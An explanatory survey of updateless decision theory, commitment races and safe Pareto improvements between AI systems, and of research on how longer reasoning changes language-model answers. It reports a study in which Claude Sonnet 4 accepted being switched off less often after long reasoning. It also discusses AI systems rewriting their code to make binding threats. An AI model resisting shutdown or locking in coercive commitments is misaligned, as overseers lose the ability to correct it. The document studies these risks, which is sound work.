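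Suppose an agent starts out 99% confident of a mathematical claim that is false. Omega asks it for $5,000 every week because the claim is false, and would have paid it $100 a week if the claim had been true. At the agent's initial confidence, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = $49 a week. An agent that follows this policy keeps paying even after it has proved the claim false, and Wyeth would not build a robot to behave that way.

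Wyeth thinks the agent should make new commitments using everything it knows at the time. If it learns about Omega's offers before it computes the digit, it can bind itself to pay. If it already knows the digit, it refuses, without considering what it would have promised when it knew less. Wyeth concedes that such an agent could still do harm by rewriting itself when it is newly built and knows almost nothing. But it might need to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, and by then its commitments would be better informed.

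### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) proposes a compromise. It starts with the example of a machine that has to learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows, which are equally likely. If humans value rainbows, filling the world with rainbows is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. The machine will find out which they value within three seconds of being switched on.

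If the humans care only about their own world, an updateless machine waits the three seconds and makes what they want. But they may also care about what the machine would have made if their values had been different. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". The table shows how these values change each policy's expected utility if the humans care about both worlds equally.

| Policy | Humans care only about their own world | Humans care about both worlds |
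|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the second case, the updateless machine always makes rainbows, even if it learns after three seconds that humans value puppies.

Demski's remedy treats each hypothesis as a party to a negotiation. If the parties can't agree, the machine does what an ordinary updating agent would do, so each hypothesis is guaranteed at least the expected utility it would get from that. The machine looks for a policy that improves on this fallback, π<sub>0</sub>, for every hypothesis h, and chooses the one with the largest product of gains:

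$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\prod_h \Big(E_h[U \mid \pi] - E_h[U \mid \pi_0]\Big).$$

Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. In the puppy example, any change that improves the outcome under one hypothesis worsens it under the other, so the machine keeps to the fallback and makes what humans value.

Trade is possible if each world is better suited to making what the other hypothesis counts as valuable. Suppose the rainbow world could hold puppies worth 150, and the puppy world could hold rainbows worth 200. If the machine makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, the value under the rainbow hypothesis rises from 100 to 200, and the value under the puppy hypothesis rises from 90 to 150. The product of the gains is 100 × 60 = 6,000, the highest that any division of the two worlds can achieve. The machine can therefore make deals across possibilities, as updateless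 agents do, but it can't sacrifice one possibility entirely.

Whether this agent pays Omega depends on how its designer divides up the hypotheses. If "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses, because paying would lose $100 under the even one with nothing in return, and a loss under one hypothesis is enough to block the deal. If a single hypothesis covers both, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 and the agent pays. According to *Coherent Care*, an agent with a fine enough division updates on everything, and an agent with only one hypothesis is fully updateless. Under Demski's proposal, the designer must therefore decide which possibilities deserve protection instead of when to choose a policy, and the proposal doesn't yet include a way to decide.

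The proposal also has trouble when one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so at least one of the factors can never be positive, and the pair blocks improvements that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski expects this to happen often with the very broad sets of hypotheses that machine learning produces. A commenter also noticed that two losses multiply to give a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies that are worse than the fallback.

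Another commenter thought the original updateless machine was right, because if people care equally about both worlds, it hardly matters which one is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that this is correct if the 50–50 split describes what people want. But if it describes their uncertainty about what they want, a machine that always makes rainbows has a 50% chance of ignoring their true values completely. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin loosen the commitment in another way, by letting the agent revise its prior when it conceives of a new possibility.

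### Updating on computations but not on observations

A simpler compromise is to be updateless about observations but update on the results of computations. Such an agent pays after seeing tails if Omega tosses a coin, but if Omega uses a digit of pi, it refuses once it has computed that the digit is even. It doesn't have to care about worlds where mathematics is different, and it drops any policy that rests on a mathematical mistake it has since corrected. This answers Wyeth's main objection. The compromise doesn't help with Lizard World, because the agent can learn that it is on Earth only by observation.

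The compromise requires distinguishing computation from observation, which can be hard. One commenter on the 2012 post imagined a fact about the world locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Solving the problem reveals the fact, so uncertainty about the answer feels just like uncertainty about the fact.

Oddly, what the agent does under the compromise can also depend on how Omega chose the digit. Nesov points out that the digit's position can be treated as the random part. Suppose Omega picks a position by rolling dice, and the agent already knows every digit that Omega might pick. The agent still didn't know in advance which position would come up, and about half of the positions have even digits, so under the compromise it pays. If Omega had always intended to use the 10,000th digit, the agent would refuse. An agent that doesn't know how Omega chose the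 position can attribute its uncertainty to that choice, which is a fact about the world. The compromise may therefore lose less money on digits of pi than it first appears to.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests a better point at which to choose the policy. In its example, Omega pays $2 if a certain bit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 had it been 0. A second bit, the clue, matches the first 75% of the time. Without the clue, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = $0.50. The policy is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25 if the clue is 1, and 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25 if the clue is 0. An agent that looks at the clue and agrees to pay only when it is 1 will make ½ × 1.25 = $0.625 on average, which is $0.125 more than it would make by agreeing to pay without looking.

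This works only if Omega leaves the clue unchanged when it imagines the first bit being different. If Omega would change the clue as well, the agent should choose its policy before looking at the clue. In general, an agent should first learn everything the predictor will hold fixed, and then choose a policy for the rest. This is Good's theorem with policies in place of acts. The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover logical uncertainty, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

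By this standard, the compromise is right about nearly all computation. The booking program's reward doesn't depend on what it would do if arithmetic were different, so it should accept whatever its search finds. The compromise fails when a payoff depends on how someone expects the agent to respond to a particular result. In Agent Simulates Predictor, simulating the predictor is a computation, so an agent that follows the compromise accepts the result, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

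Such an agent could protect itself by making an ordinary commitment before it runs the simulation, for example by handing the choice to a simple program that always takes one box. If problems like this are rare, it may be worth making an occasional commitment so that the agent can trust its own mathematics the rest of the time. But the agent has to notice this need before it has thought very far, when its beliefs may be as crude as those of the agent that chose its policy after one second.

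## What if others can commit while the agent is still thinking?

An agent that plans to commit before it learns too much may find that somebody else has committed earlier. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. The other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash.

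Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can turn into a race. Each side gains by binding itself before the other does, so each has a reason to do it before it has thought enough. Suppose winning is worth 0 to a driver, swerving alone is worth −1 and a crash −10, and each driver gets −0.5 if both swerve. One driver thinks there is a 3% chance that the other has already thrown out the wheel. Otherwise, the other driver is still watching and will swerve on seeing a wheel go, and if both keep their wheels, both will swerve. Throwing out the wheel is then worth

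$$0.03 \times (-10) + 0.97 \times 0 = -0.3,$$

and keeping it is worth

$$0.03 \times (-1) + 0.97 \times (-0.5) = -0.515.$$

The driver throws out the wheel. If the other driver has done the same sums, both get −10.

A little more thought would have reversed both drivers' decisions. Each would have noticed that the other faced the same choice, so the 3% estimate was far too low, and above about 5% it is better to keep the wheel. But while one driver keeps thinking, the other may throw out their wheel.

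Kokotajlo compares a commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass, and the prize grows with each pass. Both do better if they keep passing for a long time, but each would like to end the game just before the other does. Similarly, the agents would all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each does better by committing a little sooner.

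The argument applies to agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to any credible threat themselves. Concern for their reputation often restrains them, just as a child might refuse to hand over lunch money today to avoid having to do it again tomorrow. But this concern can be too weak when the stakes are high, and even in repeated games, an agent that commits first can sometimes get most of the gains.

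### What it means to commit first

The advantage of committing first depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it decides, not on which one acts earlier. Suppose one firm's program binds itself in January and a rival's program binds itself in March without having heard about the first. Neither has gained anything by the time they meet in June, because neither took the other's commitment into account. Now suppose the first program can predict in January what the rival will do in March. It may give way in January, in which case the rival gains the advantage of committing first even though it acts two months later.

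An agent can therefore lose its bargaining position just by thinking. Working out that a rival will commit has the same effect as seeing the rival throw the wheel out of the window. This gives the agent a reason to become updateless before it has thought much about game theory. Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once.

Two commitments can also clash even if neither side meant to start a fight. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each think for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

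The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose two firms must divide twelve trucks and get none if they can't agree. Each truck is worth the same to either firm, but the first could use all twelve and the second could use at most six. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets six. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first firm gets eight of its possible twelve and the second gets four of its possible six. If the first firm has committed to taking eight and the second to taking six, they need fourteen trucks, so they can't agree and both get none.

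Ruinous commitments of this kind are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why they might be more common among advanced AI systems. A program can bind itself by changing its own code, while a person can't become vengeful for life just by deciding to. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't make the threat binding. Others may also be able to check an AI system's code, which makes its commitment credible, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against.

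Kokotajlo's argument shows that a race can push an agent to commit sooner than would otherwise be best, even if the agent understands that it should think longer. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and wasn't certain when writing the essay that the problem was a big one.

### How much should later information be allowed to change?

Macé and colleagues study a version of Chicken in which a driver, Alice, faces an opponent who predicts her policy, chooses the best reply to it, and moves first. The payoffs for winning, swerving alone and crashing are the same as before. If Alice's policy is to swerve when she sees the opponent dare, the opponent dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever she sees, the opponent swerves and she gets 0. Although the opponent moves first, Alice's policy is the earlier commitment because the opponent's move is a reply to it.

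Some opponents may dare whatever Alice's policy is. If the chance of meeting one is p, a policy of always daring is worth −10p, and a policy of swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1. Always daring is therefore better if p is below 10%. If winning is worth W, swerving Y and crashing C, the general threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{W-Y}{W-C}.$$

Raising the value of winning from 0 to 1 would raise the threshold to 2/11, or about 18%.

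Martín Soto argued in 2024 that agents face this trade-off with every piece of information they might learn. Alice can avoid a crash by letting her act depend on what the opponent does, but this also gives the opponent a way to control her. If she ignores what the opponent does, she avoids that control but may crash. The right choice depends on what she believes about opponents before she learns more, and no rule can determine it independently of those beliefs.

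Savage thought that a lone decision-maker is always free to ignore an observation. Soto argues that this freedom doesn't solve the problem when others can predict the agent. Alice could learn everything first and then decide what to use. But if her procedure for choosing what to ignore depends on the information, an opponent can still influence her through it. If it doesn't, she is following a policy she chose in advance.

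There is also no obvious point at which she knows enough to stop learning and commit to a policy. Someone who has thought about commitment races for three seconds has probably missed something important, and someone who has thought about them for years may have too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the family of decision theories that includes updateless ones, objected that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of information. In his view, a properly updateless agent responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't harm it unless an opponent punishes it merely for having learned something. Yudkowsky thinks such an opponent would lose by doing so.

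Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes. But it still has to decide in advance which facts may change its actions, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently. If Alice thinks that only 5% of opponents always dare, she will dare even after seeing her opponent do so. Learning what the opponent did hasn't harmed her, but she crashes if the opponent has made a similar commitment based on a similar guess. Yudkowsky's point answers the worry that updateless agents must avoid thinking, but it doesn't ensure that two such agents will have compatible policies.

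Soto argues that even superintelligent systems may fail to make their commitments compatible, because greater intelligence helps most when the difficulty of a task stays fixed. A better Go program will beat more human players, but it won't be any better at beating a copy of itself. As agents become better at cooperating, they may also become better at getting a slightly larger share than the others. Soto thinks it possible that most lines of thought are safe to pursue and that advanced systems will notice this before they commit to anything, but knows of no convincing argument that they will.

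### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes that there is any hurry. It considers agents that learn about one another only by simulating each other, for example because they live in distant parts of the universe. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it runs the simulation, because nobody else's commitment can influence it until then.

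Both sides would then commit without seeing what the other has done, so their demands might still clash. The post suggests making the damage proportional to the size of the clash. Suppose each side starts with 50% of a pie and claims 51%, which leaves 49% for the other. Each then destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. The first step leaves both with 49%. Both are now two points short, so each destroys one more point of the other's share, which leaves 48%. The process continues until each has 47%.

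Without the extra punishment, each side would destroy only what the other took above 49%, so a greedy side could claim 70% at no risk to itself. It would get 70% if the other side asked for just 30%, and 49% otherwise.

By the same arithmetic, if both sides claim x points more than half, each gets (50 − 3x)%. Two claims of 51% leave each side with 47%, but two claims of 60% leave each with only 20%. The post relies on superintelligent agents guessing each other's claims accurately, and Soto's argument gives a reason to doubt that they will.

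The post's author soon found a different problem. Some agents might effectively become rocks with ultimatums written on them, which nobody can bargain with. An agent would seem to do better by adding an exception to its policy that lets it give in to a rock, but only if the rock became one without knowing about the exception. This avoids fights with existing rocks and doesn't encourage anyone to become one on purpose. But if agents generally adopt the exception, those that become rocks before thinking it through do best, so agents again have a reason to race to commit. The author called this flaw "potentially fatal", though the sharing rule could still stop a small clash from becoming a disaster.

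Yudkowsky has suggested another response to an excessive demand, which is to refuse it just often enough to remove the incentive to make it. Suppose the first firm insists on eight of the twelve trucks, and the second thinks six each is fair. The second firm should accept slightly less than 6/8 of the time. The first firm then expects a little under 0.75 × 8 = 6 trucks, so it gains nothing by asking for eight. The second firm expects about 0.75 × 4 = 3, rather than the zero it would get by always refusing. The deal fails about a quarter of the time, even if the first firm sincerely believes eight is its fair share.

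Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, doesn't know how to turn this reasoning into a general decision theory and isn't sure a good solution exists even in principle. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a structural problem he can't resolve, and said he was describing what a solution should look like.

### Making a clash less costly

A policy of refusing bad offers can deter a demand only if the other side takes the policy into account before it commits. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before finding out that the demands add up to 120%.

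DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. The agenda proposes leaving the demands unchanged and making clashes between them less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. According to CLR's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early form of the idea in 2016.

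For example, two systems could simulate a war instead of fighting it. Suppose a war would destroy 80% of the resource, the winner would take the rest, and the first system would win 70% of the time. On average, the first system would get 14% of the resource and the second 6%. If they instead agree to simulate the war and honour the result, they get 70% and 30% on average, which is five times as much for each. They also don't have to agree on what division would be fair.

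Another example is a surrogate goal. Suppose a rival might threaten to wreck the truck firm's vehicles. The firm could give its negotiating program the goal of keeping a worthless flag flying, and weight that goal very slightly more than protecting the trucks. The rival then does best to threaten the flag. The program gives in as often as it would have to save the trucks, so the rival gets about as much from threats as before, but if the rival carries out a threat, the firm loses only the flag.

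*Renegotiation* is a more general method. Each side submits a program that first bargains exactly as that side would have done anyway. If this leads to conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes outcomes that would be better for both sides, and they adopt one if their proposals match.

These methods can fail if they change what the parties demand. A system that expects a harmless simulated war might demand 80% instead of 50%. Its opponent would foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that might reassure the opponent. Under participation independence, a system demands the same amount whether or not the opponent takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't take part. A system that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% had it known the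 opponent wouldn't take part, meets only the first condition. Researchers haven't settled whether the second is necessary.

The answer affects how soon an agent should act. If the second condition is necessary, the firm may have to give its program the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. A program that already cares about the flag has a reason not to demand too much, because it loses something if a rival threatens the flag. If the firm sets the demands first, expecting rivals to threaten only a flag that it doesn't care about, it has less reason to hold back. So if the condition is necessary, a firm that postpones all its commitments until it has finished thinking could miss the chance to make a useful one.

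The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and others have proved that under certain conditions, all the agents will prefer the same one. The proof assumes that agents commit independently of each other, so it doesn't cover a race in which one announces its commitment first. Finding an improvement can also take a lot of computation. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They show that determining whether a safe improvement exists can be done efficiently in some cases but is NP-hard in others.

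In the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, one commenter asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but worries that they or their developers might accidentally rule it out first. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. Another commenter thought that smart agents could follow a policy that makes threats unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that an opponent might have committed to a threat while expecting a different policy.

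There is little evidence about current systems. DiGiovanni found them mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, but calls this evidence anecdotal. DiGiovanni's follow-up guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), explains how to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group has begun this testing but that a staff shortage is holding it back.

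### Discovering a possibility after committing

An agent that commits in a hurry may have wrong credences and may also have missed some possibilities altogether. The second truck firm might never have heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when it vowed to take at least six trucks. If it then meets a firm that sincerely considers an eight–four split fair, it has to decide whether its vow still holds.

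Awareness growth means thinking of a possibility that was missing from one's earlier beliefs. It is hard to describe with Bayes' rule, which only redistributes credence among possibilities the agent already has in mind. If Alice is certain that one of two hypotheses is true, and then thinks of a third that is incompatible with both, the rule leaves the third with a credence of zero.

One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old credences. If the first two hypotheses had credences of 2/3 and 1/3, and the new one should get 40%, the old ones fall to 40% and 20%. The proposal doesn't specify what credence the new hypothesis should get, and some philosophers object that thinking of it may also be a reason to change the ratio between the others. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that ordinary Bayesianism can handle awareness growth, because the agent is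 learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities that its beliefs already covered.

Macé and colleagues ask how awareness growth should affect a commitment. In their example, Alice has committed to daring whatever she sees. She is certain that any opponent will predict this and swerve, because it has never occurred to her that someone might dare regardless. When her opponent dares, Alice realises that such opponents may exist, and she still has time to swerve.

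A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This makes it consistent over time, but it may crash because of something it failed to think of. It may even have no plan to follow if it discovers that the planned act is impossible.

An open-minded agent works out what credences it should have had at the start, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that was best by those credences, among the policies that fit what it has already done. An agent that used ordinary updating would always swerve after seeing the opponent dare, since a crash is worse. Alice instead considers how likely such an opponent was at the start, and swerves only if that probability is above 10%.

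The table compares her two policies if 5% or 20% of opponents dare regardless.

| Alice's policy | Against an opponent who replies to her policy | Against one who always dares | Average at 5% | Average at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep daring | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Swerve after the discovery | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Even an open-minded Alice should keep daring if she decides that the figure should have been 5%. At 20%, she should swerve.

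Her choice therefore depends on how she arrives at the figure. If she divided her credence equally between the two kinds of opponent, she would get 50% and swerve. Macé and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest she might do better to consider how potential opponents came to reason as they do. They don't offer a general method for choosing the revised credences, and they leave open how to deal with uncertainty about logic. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a commenter adds that the original proposal also let an agent revise its prior after thinking harder about how to choose one. An agent could then go back on a commitment without meeting a surprising opponent.

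### When others can exploit an open mind

An opponent who can predict Alice's policy will also predict how she will respond to a discovery. Suppose that if she thought of opponents who always dare, she would settle on 20% and swerve. An ordinary opponent, who would have swerved if she were certain to dare, now does better by daring. This makes her think of opponents who always dare, and she swerves even though this opponent isn't one of them. She gets −1, while a closed-minded driver would have got 0 against the same opponent.

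Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best strategy is to make it aware of something, and it then does worse against that adversary than it would have done under its old policy. They define two kinds of open-minded agent:

- The ex-ante optimal version always switches to the policy that is best by its revised prior, even if this lets others exploit it.
- The unexploitable version does the same unless switching would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before the discovery.

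In Alice's game, no policy can be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior when that prior gives more than a 10% chance that the opponent always dares. Once Alice has committed to daring, she can prevent exploitation only by continuing to dare after the discovery. If the chance is 20%, daring is worth −2 on average, while swerving is worth −1.

Macé and colleagues prefer the first version. If Alice had known about both kinds of opponent from the start and thought that 20% would always dare, she would have chosen to swerve on seeing a dare. Ordinary opponents would have taken advantage of that too, but she would have accepted this loss to avoid crashing, which is worse. The unexploitable version avoids being exploited however much it loses by doing so, and in this game it accepts a loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 1.

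This seems right for a single game with fixed opponents, but it doesn't end the race. An opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded has a reason to commit to strange behaviour she hasn't thought of, hoping she will revise her prior and give way. One possible defence is that others can influence her only by telling her about possibilities she would have wanted to consider anyway. That works if she can judge how likely each possibility was at the start, but if she gives too much weight to whatever has just surprised her, opponents will learn to surprise her.

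Alice might also want to close her mind before anyone can do this. Macé and colleagues list conditions, at least one of which must hold for an open-minded agent to want to close its mind. Keeping an open mind may take too much computation, or the agent may expect later discoveries to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now. Others may also treat a closed-minded agent better, because a fixed policy is easier to simulate than one that might change with each new idea, and so can be a more effective commitment. An agent that closes its mind for this last reason must do it before its opponents finish simulating it, and it gives up its protection against whatever it hasn't yet thought of.

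## Do language models reach better answers when they think longer?

An agent has little reason to keep an open mind if its later conclusions are no better than its earlier ones. Researchers can test whether a language model's conclusions improve by comparing the answers it gives at different points in its reasoning.

### How researchers count reversals

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes an early version of the test, in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning traces short and found that the answer often stayed the same, especially in larger models. Caldarella and colleagues use a finer version. They have the model write a complete trace, split it into steps at the line breaks, and then make the model answer before the first step and after each step. To get each answer, they add a sentence in the model's voice saying it has suddenly solved the problem,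 followed by the opening of a final answer. The model fills in the rest, and they mark it right or wrong.

Between a cut and the end of the trace, a wrong answer can become right or a right one wrong. The effect on accuracy is the difference between the two rates:

$$A_{\text{end}} - A_{\text{cut}} = P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong}).$$

A model can therefore abandon many right answers and still gain from thinking, as long as it corrects more wrong ones.

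### Right answers that models abandon

Caldarella and colleagues tested five openly available models that reason about pictures, using six sets of questions on diagrams, photographs and mathematics. They also tested Qwen3 and InternS1 on text alone. All seven models date from 2025. The table shows some of the results, including those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

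| Model and test | Accuracy with no reasoning | With full reasoning | Stopping at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| R1-VL, MathVerse (problems with figures) | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |
| DualMind-VLM, AI2D (science diagrams) | 82.9% | 83.3% | 87.2% |

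The gap between the last two columns is the share of questions on which the model reached the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the gap was 22.1%. Among the picture models, it ranged from 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on AI2D to 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision, a harder set of mathematics problems. The right answer often appeared early. Qwen3 wrote an average of about 373 steps per AIME problem, but stopping at the first right answer would have cut this to 30.

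No real agent could stop this way, because finding the ideal stopping point requires knowing the right answer, and an agent that already had the answer wouldn't need to reason. Caldarella and colleagues use ideal stopping only to measure how much accuracy the models lose by continuing to reason.

The measure also counts lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random among four options at each of ten cuts, it will be right at least once on 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup> = 94% of questions, but right at the last cut on only 25%. It would then seem to abandon the right answer on 69% of questions, although its later guesses are no worse than its earlier ones.

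Guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, models should abandon right answers more often on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be correct. But Caldarella and colleagues found that the picture models ended up wrong on 11% of the multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly at some point, compared with 24% of the free-form ones. The free-form questions may have been harder, though.

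In the table's first two accuracy columns, which don't depend on knowing when to stop, reasoning helped in every row. On AIME, Qwen3's helpful reversals outnumbered its harmful ones by 33 per 100 attempts. On AI2D, DualMind-VLM gained only 0.4 points, and ThinkLite-VL, another picture model, did slightly worse with reasoning on one set of questions.

### Why models change right answers to wrong ones

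Caldarella and colleagues had another model compare the last correct point with the final answer in 4,842 traces from the picture models. It classified each failure as a misreading of the picture, a calculation error or a logical error. Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any model on any set of questions. Misreadings reached 74% of failures for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision, and logical errors reached 71% for R1-VL on MathVerse.

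In one trace, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a wall, then decided that there were only two on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. In another, a model had to say which animal would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, even though, by its own explanation, herring would increase.

Stopping models early made them lose right answers more often. When the researchers stopped each trace as soon as the answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of questions on which a model lost a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model may switch from a right answer to a wrong one and back again, and an early stop can leave it with the wrong one. Training a model to reason only when necessary worked somewhat better.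 DualMind-VLM, which was trained this way, wrote half as many steps as VL-Rethinker, a model trained to think more, and was about equally accurate. It lost right answers on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker.

### Other estimates of the harm

Studies that count differently get much smaller numbers. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) followed a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Of the 379 traces in which the model had the right answer at an early checkpoint, only 1% to 4% ended with a wrong one. The count depends on how often the researchers ask the model for an answer, because more frequent checks find more answers that were right only briefly.

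The same study shows that a forced answer can differ from the one the model would reach if it kept reasoning. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately, the model gave the inserted one 64% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model should keep reasoning at such points.

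When models reason about images, they can reverse themselves with almost no change in overall accuracy. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) examined about 111,000 traces in which four models repeatedly described what they saw in an image. From one look to the next, the description changed from right to wrong 4.2% of the time and from wrong to right 4.0% of the time. The final answer agreed with the later look more often than with the earlier one, even though the later look was no more accurate.

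*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds more harm from longer thinking. It cut the reasoning traces of six models every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. Depending on the model, final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. However, with only 16 answers, the accuracy estimate at a single cut has a standard error of up to 12.5 points. The highest of many such estimates will usually be too high, so part of the drop may be due to chance. The study also found that early steps raised accuracy more often than they lowered it, while most later steps made no measurable difference.

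### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for problems that models get wrong by thinking too much. They tested nine models from the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In one task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, reads some irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

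The model got nearly all of these questions right without thinking, so they could hardly have shown a benefit from it. They do show how thinking can make answers worse. In its traces, the model often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently because it was trying to use everything in the question.

Familiar wording had a similar effect. One question gave a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it instead of answering "one". Adding irrelevant statements made o3 *more* accurate on such questions, perhaps because it no longer recognised the paradox.

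In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

It is hard to tell from such studies whether long reasoning causes errors or whether models reason for longer when they are already going wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought far more often. Those errors may have come from dropping each line of thought too soon. Gema and colleagues partly address the question of cause by testing the models in two ways. They told each model how much to reason in one test, then set no amount in the other and compared longer and shorter attempts at the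 same question.

With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest, but it did not fall like this when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Likewise, longer attempts at logic puzzles were consistently worse only when the models chose the length. Much of the pattern in these cases probably arises because confused models both reason longer and make more mistakes. Claude Opus 4's errors on the fruit questions are better evidence that reasoning itself does harm, because they increased with longer reasoning whether the model or the researchers set the amount.

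More reasoning also changed some models' stated preferences. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. For o3, the figure rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

### Forcing a model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made a model reason longer by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait", sometimes repeatedly. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length of the reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

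They suggest that extra thinking mainly makes the answers more varied. In their simplified model, answers are numbers on a line, spread around some centre with variance s². The centre is a distance d from the best answer, and an answer earns less the further it is from the best one, following a bell curve with variance r². The expected reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(r^2+s^2)}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2(r^2+s^2)}\Big),$$

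which is highest when r² + s² = d². If the answers are centred far from the best one, spreading them out helps at first because more of them land near it. Past that point, more spread does harm. If the centre is already right, any extra spread does harm.

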